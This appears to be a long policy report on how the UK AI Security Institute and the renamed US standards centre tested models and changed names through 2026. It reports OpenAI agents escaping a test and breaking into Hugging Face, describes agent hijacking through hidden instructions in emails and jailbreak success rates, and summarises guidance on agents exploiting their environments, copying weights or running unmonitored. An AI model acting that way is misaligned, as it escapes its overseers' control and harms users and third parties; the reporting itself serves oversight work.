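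The largest of these studies appeared in *Science* in December 2025. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that more than 76,000 people took part. Researchers measured participants' views on political issues before and after they talked to one of several models. Larger models changed more minds, but training a model to persuade made a bigger difference than size. With such training, a small model that anyone can download could rival a much larger one. Some of the most effective techniques, such as telling a model to fill its answers with facts, also made its claims less accurate.

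That study compared models with one another. A team from the institute and Oxford University, led by Kobi Hackenburg, then compared models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The team registered its plans in advance and ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. Some could choose their subjects, research them beforehand and practise for hours, and were offered £1,000 bonuses.

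The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, they were more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed answers on a questionnaire, because participants gave up money.

The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply quickly. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and keep its messages to human length, coached experts could match it. This helps explain the result but isn't very reassuring, since nobody has to slow a chatbot down outside a laboratory. A fairer objection is that all the conversations were in text, whereas a canvasser at the door can also use voice, expression and physical presence.

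Neither study shows how often AI changes minds in everyday life, where people must first choose to talk to it. In the institute's survey of nearly 2,500 voters, 32 percent of chatbot users said they had used one to look into election issues in the week before the 2024 general election, or about 13 percent of eligible voters. Researchers also ran experiments in which some people learned about political issues from a chatbot and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. The AI Security Institute noted that other studies had reached different results and called the question open.

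Kyle had said that the institute would not concern itself with freedom of speech. These studies come close to the subject but do not contradict him, because the researchers measured how chatbots affect people's beliefs and did not rule on which opinions a chatbot may express. These government scientists did have to judge whether political claims were accurate, but they evidently did so without the political quarrel one would expect from Kyle's argument about bias.

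The institute also studied emotional reliance on AI, which has even less to do with attackers. It surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social contact in the previous year; 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Researchers also examined a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the number rose more than thirtyfold. Many users described anxiety, low mood or restlessness, and some wrote that they had been losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities.

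The survey is good evidence of how common the habit is, but it does not show that the habit does harm. The forum evidence is more worrying, but people who join a forum about AI companions are probably more attached to them than most users are. Customers of any popular service also complain when it fails. The descriptions of withdrawal are harder to explain that way, but they are self-reported, and nobody examined the users. The institute has also run randomised trials on emotional dependence, which are better suited to showing cause and effect.

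The fact that the institute did this research at all matters more for the argument about its name. Any harm to a person who becomes too attached to a chatbot comes from a product that works as its makers intended, not from a terrorist, a thief or a foreign state. Under the British government's 2023 definitions, this would be a safety issue, and it is one of the "psychological effects" that ministers then listed under societal impacts. Likewise, the institute ran a pilot study in early 2026 of how much AI increases workers' productivity.

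### Money, staff and legal status

Kyle's department no longer exists. In July 2026 Burnham's government divided its responsibilities among other ministries and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute now tells job applicants that it has "direct lines to No. 10".

The institute has also received more money. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research and for developing technical standards. That is more than the £100 million Rishi Sunak's government gave the original taskforce at its start, but the Treasury did not say how many years the new money must cover, so the annual amount is unclear. The same package also funded other security work outside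 the institute, including £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in computer systems and £60 million for cyber defence.

The institute is less open about its size. In May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. Beaumont, then its director, wrote in December 2025 that the team was growing, but he gave no number. The institute calls itself the world's "largest and best-funded" team working to understand the risks of advanced AI in a job advertisement, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*.

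The AI Security Institute is still part of a government department and still cannot require a company to submit a model for testing. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the institute's staff wrote that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. They hoped that good practice, worked out with the companies, could later form the basis of technical standards.

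In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, the Commons committee chair, wrote to the AI minister about it in September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient or whether the government is considering new legal requirements.

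### Did Kyle keep his promise?

Unlike Kyle, Beaumont said the remit had changed, writing at the end of 2025 that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". But "more focused" is an odd description of an institute that had added crime, emotional reliance and the spread of AI through society to its subjects within a year. The phrase fits the decision to leave out bias much better than it fits the programme as a whole.

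Kyle kept his promise to the people who were already testing models for dangerous abilities, and they continued with more money and harder tests. He was wrong only in that the work grew, much of it in subjects that the word "security" describes badly. His promise on bias was easy to keep. About half of what the institute does falls outside the work on hackers, terrorists and criminals that its new name suggests.

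## What the US centre worked on under its new name

While the UK institute added subjects, the US centre ran similar tests with far less money and, for much of 2026, no permanent director. It had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, but had published few of them. Most of the detailed results it released after June 2025 are about Chinese models, and its six tasks include comparing these with American ones.

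### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The centre's first large publication under its new name was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump had told the centre to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The centre used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

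The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. DeepSeek was also more expensive, despite its reputation for being cheap. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average to reach the same results.

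The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent abandon its user's task and follow those instructions instead. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the centre's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

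The centre then tested how often the models repeated what it called inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. It used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to i-HLS, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gave V3.1's rate as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

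In late 2025 the centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and again found that answers varied with the language of the question. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. NIST had enlarged the set of questions by then and warned readers not to compare these scores directly with those in the first report.

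### Objections to the method

Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a national victory. He said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford thought the evidence did not justify the alarm, and pointed out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the centre had reported no malicious code, no backdoors and no data theft by the models.

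Hartford's objection is stronger against Lutnick's language than against the measurements. A model that follows a stranger's hidden instructions is a hazard to the company using it, whatever its developer intended. But the centre's duties included looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, so a reader of Lutnick's statement could easily think the centre had found some.

Other critics thought the cost comparison was unfair. Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* complained that users can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, whereas customers of closed American models must pay for each use. It also cited a testing firm's finding that newer DeepSeek models, which the centre had not included, performed equally well at less than half the price. The first complaint matters mainly to organisations with enough hardware to run a large model.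 The second applies to any printed comparison, because prices in this market change within weeks.

NIST did not answer these points when it updated its summary in November 2025, but its later evaluations address some of them. In the spring of 2026 the centre tested a newer DeepSeek model and reported that it was cheaper than its closest American rival on most benchmarks. This makes it harder to argue that the centre arranged its cost comparisons to favour American companies.

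Another difficulty is that the centre tested Chinese and American models under different conditions. In a 2026 report that explains its methods more fully, the centre says it ran Chinese models on its own servers without extra safeguards, as a company that downloaded them might. It tested the security of American models with their developers' filters in place. This is a sensible way to find out what a typical user would face, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves rather than the filters.

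### How far behind is China?

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, was more technical and had no statement from Lutnick. The centre estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had reported figures that put it level with American models released two months earlier.

To get a single measure of ability from many tests, the centre used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). The chance is one half when ability and difficulty are equal, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. The centre found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then scaled the abilities so that every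 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than twelve times V4 Pro's.

The centre's single score gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 percent against 100 on one test. Most of its deficit came from three other benchmarks, where it scored 32 percent against GPT-5.5's 71 in cyber, 44 against 78 in translating programs between languages, and 46 against 79 in abstract reasoning.

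The last two of these benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the answers, but outsiders can't check the questions. The centre also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only part of the test. It did commit to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have produced a flattering gap in the simplest way, by choosing benchmarks according to their results.

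Two more assessments followed in July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the Beijing company's model as probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. GLM-5.2 matched an American model about six months older in general ability and one about four months older in cyber ability.

GLM-5.2 resisted attack much better than the DeepSeek models of 2025. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, though an automated system that kept generating new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when the centre asked it to build working attacks on a browser component, over as many as 300 steps, without stating such a purpose.

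The centre worked with the UK institute on the second July assessment, which covered Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's target date for making it downloadable. It gave defenders at least a rough idea of what attackers could do with the model once they could download it.

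The main test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, so one success suggests more danger to small, badly protected businesses than to a bank.

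The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Six days earlier, the centre had measured GLM-5.2 at about 21 percent on its own version of the test, so small differences between such scores mean little. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is clearer. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

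The scope of the assessments changed over these ten months.

| Model | Published | Capability | Cost | Hijacking | Harmful requests | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | 23 July 2026 | Cyber only | No | No | Cyber only | No |

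By 2026 the centre was publishing work much like the UK institute's, and none of the three later reports tested for Chinese state narratives. The results also gave less support to Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", since Chinese developers were now within months of the frontier.

### DualChem, one project under three names

A chemistry test called DualChem is the most direct example of research that continued through the renamings. In February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, it agreed to work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The work continued under the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Scale published the result on 28 October 2026, after the centre had taken its third name. They worked under the same type of cooperative research agreement that NIST uses for its consortium.

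According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the idea grew out of Scale's conversations with the original institute, and government officials chose chemistry as the first subject. DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and planning their synthesis. Specialists selected the questions, and people with doctorates reviewed them. Earlier tests consisted mostly of plainly harmful requests, while DualChem contains realistic questions whose answers could help either an honest chemist or a poisoner.

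Scale ran the test on about 30 leading models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, was more surprised by how the models handled risk. She had expected them to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit and to answer those with low risk and high benefit, but they did not follow that pattern. Even models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it.

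Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since most people who ask about chemical synthesis are not planning a crime. But the models' judgements of severity differed widely from the experts', which suggests that many models did not take the danger into account at all. DualChem alone cannot show how much a beginner would gain from the answers. That would take a human uplift study.

The test took 20 months to appear, and Scale's account of it is a private company's description of its own product. But the subject, the partner and the kind of agreement stayed the same through two changes of name and a change in the centre's stated mission.

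### Guidance on testing and on runaway agents

The centre also writes advice for people who test AI systems. In early 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, noting that consistent methods were "only beginning to emerge". NIST lists two further documents, on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring systems after release. In another agreement, the centre committed to helping the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI products before federal offices use them.

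On 24 November the centre turned to uplift, the question DualChem leaves open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The UK institute had already run uplift experiments. Agreed methods would make its results easier to compare with those of other laboratories.

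The guidance that departs furthest from the centre's stated priorities came out in October, three months after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST published with the National Security Agency and CISA, the infrastructure security agency, gives developers ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, stopping, recovering from and reporting incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do.

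Much of the advice applies ordinary computer security to the AI agent itself. Developers should give an agent access only to what its task requires, restrict its internet connection, and build a quick way to shut it down. They should expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, and watch for ways an agent could copy its own weights or run unmonitored. If something goes wrong, the developer should preserve the evidence, strengthen the containment before restarting the agent, and tell the government.

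The three agencies call an incident a "control incident" only if nobody instructed the AI system to act as it did. An unauthorised payment that an agent makes on its own initiative is a control incident, but one that a criminal tricks it into making with a hidden message is not, because the agent was following the criminal's instructions. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target.

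This amounts to loss of control, which the centre's six tasks do not mention. Lutnick's department had told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and by October 2026 companies had unintentionally demonstrated this risk.

### Money and directors

The centre did this work on a small budget. Congress allots it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, because it had also borrowed $10 million over two years from a government fund for modernising technology. On that basis, the UK institute had almost six times as much money. It also had more than three times as many staff. Both budget comparisons imply a British budget of $80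 million to $90 million.

Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute but none found by the US centre. This is a rough measure, because companies choose what to mention and the centre may report some findings only within government. Transformer's sources still rated the centre's experts, including Paul Christiano, who remained its head of AI safety, among the best in Washington.

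The centre expanded its agreements with developers while its leadership was unstable. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

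The centre appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April. The White House forced him out four days after he started. The reason was his connection with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a report in The Hill cited by PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July, and the department did not say why. The Hill reported that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman has run the centre since then while remaining director of NIST.

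### The halt in publication

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources, described this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order. Officials worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share the results within government.

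Trump had signed the order, number 14409, on 2 June. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to the two White House officials responsible for science and for cybersecurity, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His letter came two months before August, when the Associated Press says the first questions from Congress came.

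There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. But the UK institute published its evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same year, so a government can tell the public roughly how dangerous a model is without explaining how to carry out an attack with it.

The halt was not complete, as the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, more than a month after the reported instruction. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or temporarily relaxed the rule, but they have not said which.

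The centre resumed publishing guidance in October and November, so the Associated Press's statement on 8 November that it has stopped publishing its research is no longer accurate. It has not visibly resumed model assessments. On 5 December, the latest assessment in NIST's list of AI news was Kimi K3's. That list is incomplete because it omits GLM-5.2, but the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its latest news in late November.

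### Reporting to the White House

The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but its staff increasingly answer to the president's advisers. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

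Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Readers of the centre's reports also need to trust that its testers would publish unwelcome results.

Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. It lacked influence where it was. Transformer found that it played only a marginal part when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, even though its staff had apparently tested the model days before. The White House also left it off the list of agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws.

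The centre had already lost much of the independence that critics want to defend. Although it was formally part of the Commerce Department, the White House removed its director in April and restricted its publications in June, both before the reported plan to move its officials. Better access to the White House could therefore be worth having, but Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the halt in publication, so the centre may gain readers there while the public sees less of its work.

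The president's advisers cannot give the centre a larger permanent budget on their own, because Congress controls the appropriation. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law and authorise $20 million a year. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence or state department, on the grounds that officials in a department whose mission is economic growth may not want to hear that a product is dangerous.

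## Later changes of name: the international network and the US centre again

The US centre took its third name in autumn 2026, three months after a House committee unanimously approved a different one. The international group that both institutes belong to had already removed "safety" from its title. Of these three decisions, only the House bill would change a body's duties as well as its name.

### The international network

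The Biden administration hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They wanted common ways of testing advanced models. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST used the new name in early 2026, when it announced that the network had published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI.

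The new title describes the members' methods and leaves out their purpose. The White House had made a similar cut when it shortened the description of NIST's consortium in July 2025. Leaving out the purpose is practical for a group of governments because laboratories in Tokyo and Washington can agree on how many times to run a test, or how to report its margin of error, even when their ministers disagree about which harms matter.

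The Trump administration probably pressed for the change. It had removed "safety" from its own centre's name six months earlier and had told the centre to oppose foreign regulation, so it would have found a network of "safety institutes" awkward to defend at home. But this is inferred only from its motives, and any member could have pointed out that the old title no longer fitted. By the summer of 2025 neither the British nor the American body was called a "safety institute", and the EU took part through its AI Office, which had never had that title.

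Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea each still had an AI Safety Institute when the network dropped "safety" from its name. India, which was not a founding member, had announced one in January 2025. Australia's government chose the same name for a new institute in late November 2025, nine months after Peter Kyle's speech in Munich and shortly before the network's change. Two weeks before Kyle's speech, France had set up a national institute for the evaluation and *sécurité* of AI, a French word that can mean either safety or security.

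Governments in the same network, working on the same testing problems, kept the word "safety" in these names, which makes it harder to see the British and American changes as part of a worldwide retreat from the word. These governments had less reason to drop it, because none of them had to persuade Republican lawmakers that AI safety was not a cover for censorship.

### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had sponsored the 2024 bill for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", proposed another bill in 2026. The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days. "Security" would replace "Standards" in the centre's name, leaving the abbreviation CAISI unchanged.

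The 16-page document contains traces of three names for one small office because the drafters had not finished removing the older ones. One heading still refers to "advancement and reliability", as in 2024, and the table of contents entry calls the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Under Obernolte's draft, the centre would measure risks from AI, including risks to national and economic security. It would also help companies and federal agencies exchange information to reduce those risks, and keep the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation.

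The director's duties are more specific. The first is to improve the security of AI systems and reduce the risk of misuse, and the draft lists seven kinds of threat. They include model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by querying it many times, and serialization attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in the file that stores a model. The draft also lists jailbreaks and prompt injection, the technique used in the centre's hijacking tests. Other duties cover voluntary agreements to test advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

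"Security" fits these duties in all three senses used in the British founding paper. The draft never uses the word "safety", but it would also have the centre support standards for reliability, robustness and interpretability (research into how a model arrives at its outputs). Engineers would usually count reliability as a safety matter.

The draft would drop the centre's duty to resist foreign regulation. The director could instead share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the law treats as adversaries. This would restore some of the cooperation the Biden administration planned, but without describing it in terms of safety.

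The director could also decide whether to publish an evaluation. This power matters because administration officials told the centre that same month to stop publishing its assessments. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who might therefore be unable to use the power under pressure from above. The centre would need a company's consent before publishing any information the company had supplied, and no American government body, federal or local, could use that information to regulate the company's related activity.

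Obernolte's bill would give the centre's director no power to make or enforce rules. Critics and supporters of the 2025 renaming had both wanted Congress to give the centre a firmer basis. The bill would do so, but only for five years, after which the whole section on the centre would expire.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members' main disagreement with the draft was over funding. Obernolte called his own figure of $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

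The bill has not become law. After the committee vote, it still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a larger draft that would combine the centre's legal basis with a federal override of many state AI laws. The override is far more divisive than the centre, so the unanimous committee vote will be a poor guide to the centre's prospects if lawmakers tie the two together.

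### "Super intelligence"

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. It instructs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), agencies must use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

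The order gives super intelligence (SI) the same definition that federal law gives AI. The definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. In federal documents, SI therefore includes programs that recommend films.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a separate definition to Congress and to consider changing the existing one. The deadline fell on 28 November.

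NIST quickly adopted the new term. *Super intelligence* (2017), its page about the agency's AI work, first went online nine years before the order, and NIST last modified it on the afternoon after Trump signed. The page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" directly beneath the new heading, so NIST has renamed the subject but not the framework.

The US centre changed its name in the same period. It was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when it published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. By October, when it issued its guidance on runaway agents, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so the change came in the weeks after the order. Officials avoided the forbidden term but kept its initials in the acronym CAISSI, where they stand for "Advancing Innovation".

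### The same six tasks

NIST lists six tasks on its page for the renamed centre. The table compares them with those the Commerce Department issued in June 2025 and with the House bill.

| Subject | Six tasks, June 2025 | House bill, June 2026 | Six tasks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | "measure and improve the security of AI systems" | Security and reliability, including robustness and interpretability | The same as in 2025, with "SI systems" |
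| Testing by agreement | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Classified and unclassified tests; nuclear, radiological and economic risks added | The same as in 2025, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Rival countries | "the state of international AI competition" | Comparisons of American and adversaries' systems | "the state of international SI competition" |
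| Hidden dangers in foreign systems | "malign foreign influence" and backdoors | Security flaws and "malign foreign activity" | The same as in 2025, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Other agencies | Joint work on evaluations | Consultation, and a place in White House discussions of AI policy | The same as in 2025 |
| Other governments | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"; American dominance of AI standards | Permission to cooperate with similar institutes | The same as in 2025, with "SI standards" |

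The last column is the same as the first except for one noun, which NIST's staff replaced to carry out an order about vocabulary. They even kept "Department of Defense", although Trump had authorised "Department of War" as another name for it in September 2025.

The centre's name and mandate have not always changed together. In March 2025 NIST removed safety and fairness from the agreement with its research partners while the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. That June, Lutnick changed both the name and the mission. In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed without a change to its mission, yet in the same month it published guidance on AI agents acting without instructions, a subject missing from both versions of its task list. A new name is therefore poor evidence of new work, and finding out what changed requires comparing the official duties before and after and looking at what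 the staff published.

The two decisions about the centre's name also had different origins. Lutnick was dealing with one institution and gave reasons for changing it, though they were unclear. Trump was changing a word throughout the government, and the centre's name happened to contain it, so his reasons for preferring "super intelligence" don't indicate what he wanted from the centre's laboratory.

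The new term could still affect the centre's mandate later. Every testing task now refers to "SI systems", and Kratsios was told to reconsider the definition behind that phrase. If Congress limited "super intelligence" to the most capable models, the centre's duties would narrow even if its task list stayed the same. A definition that matched the current law would leave those duties unchanged.

### Arguments over the new term

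Trump objected mainly to the word "artificial". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that the word made the technology sound fake. On the day of the order he called the technology "extreme intelligence" and "superior intelligence", as quoted in IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the old name implies that these tools merely copy human thinking.

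The objection to "artificial" has some merit, because the word can mean either man-made or imitation, and many AI systems solve problems in ways that no person would. But "super" does not correct the error, because it describes how good the intelligence is, not where it comes from or how it works. A term such as "machine intelligence" would have met the objection without implying that the machines are more intelligent than people.

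The only consultation cited in the order was a poll on Truth Social, the president's own social network. Stanciuc reports that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence". The voters were mostly the president's followers, and they could not vote to keep the old name.

Others saw a political purpose in the order. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The setting supports that interpretation, since Trump signed the order on the day he gathered technology executives at the White House to agree on a voluntary accord. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the accord as a four-tier framework of internal controls, stress tests and audits by independent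 evaluators. Asked about regulation, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and pointed to the Justice Department and the FBI as a check on wrongdoing.

Many researchers object that the term already has a meaning. Jason Blazakis explains in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that it refers to machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field. By that standard, the federal usage is premature. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The best models outscore people with doctorates on the UK institute's biology questions, so "super" is defensible for some tasks, but it is much harder to defend for everything the statute covers.

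The term is also a strange choice for an administration that wants to calm fears of AI. Blazakis contrasts optimists, who expect superintelligence to bring abundance, with writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building it before anyone knows how to control it could end in human extinction. The president has named the centre after the technology that those writers most fear. He wrote on Truth Social that people who refused the new term would be "THE ENEMY!" TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Musk has promised to change his company's name as well.

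The centre's official vocabulary now applies the word "superintelligence" to every model its evaluators test. This could cause confusion if they one day need to report whether a model has reached superintelligence in the researchers' sense. They can define a narrower term in each report, but foreign laboratories and the public may overlook the definition.

Lawyers expect similar confusion elsewhere. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes the change as linguistic and warns organisations that they will have to manage two vocabularies, with "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in statutes, contracts and their own policies. Wiley adds that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards. Such a divergence would conflict with the centre's task of securing American dominance of those standards, since the committees that write them still call the subject artificial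 intelligence.

Obernolte's draft bill would add to the difficulty. Trump's order does not apply to statutes, so if Congress passed the bill unchanged, the centre's legal name would include "AI" again. The bill would also add the abbreviation "AI" to the paragraph of federal law from which the order takes its definition of super intelligence.

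## What became of work on bias and harmful content

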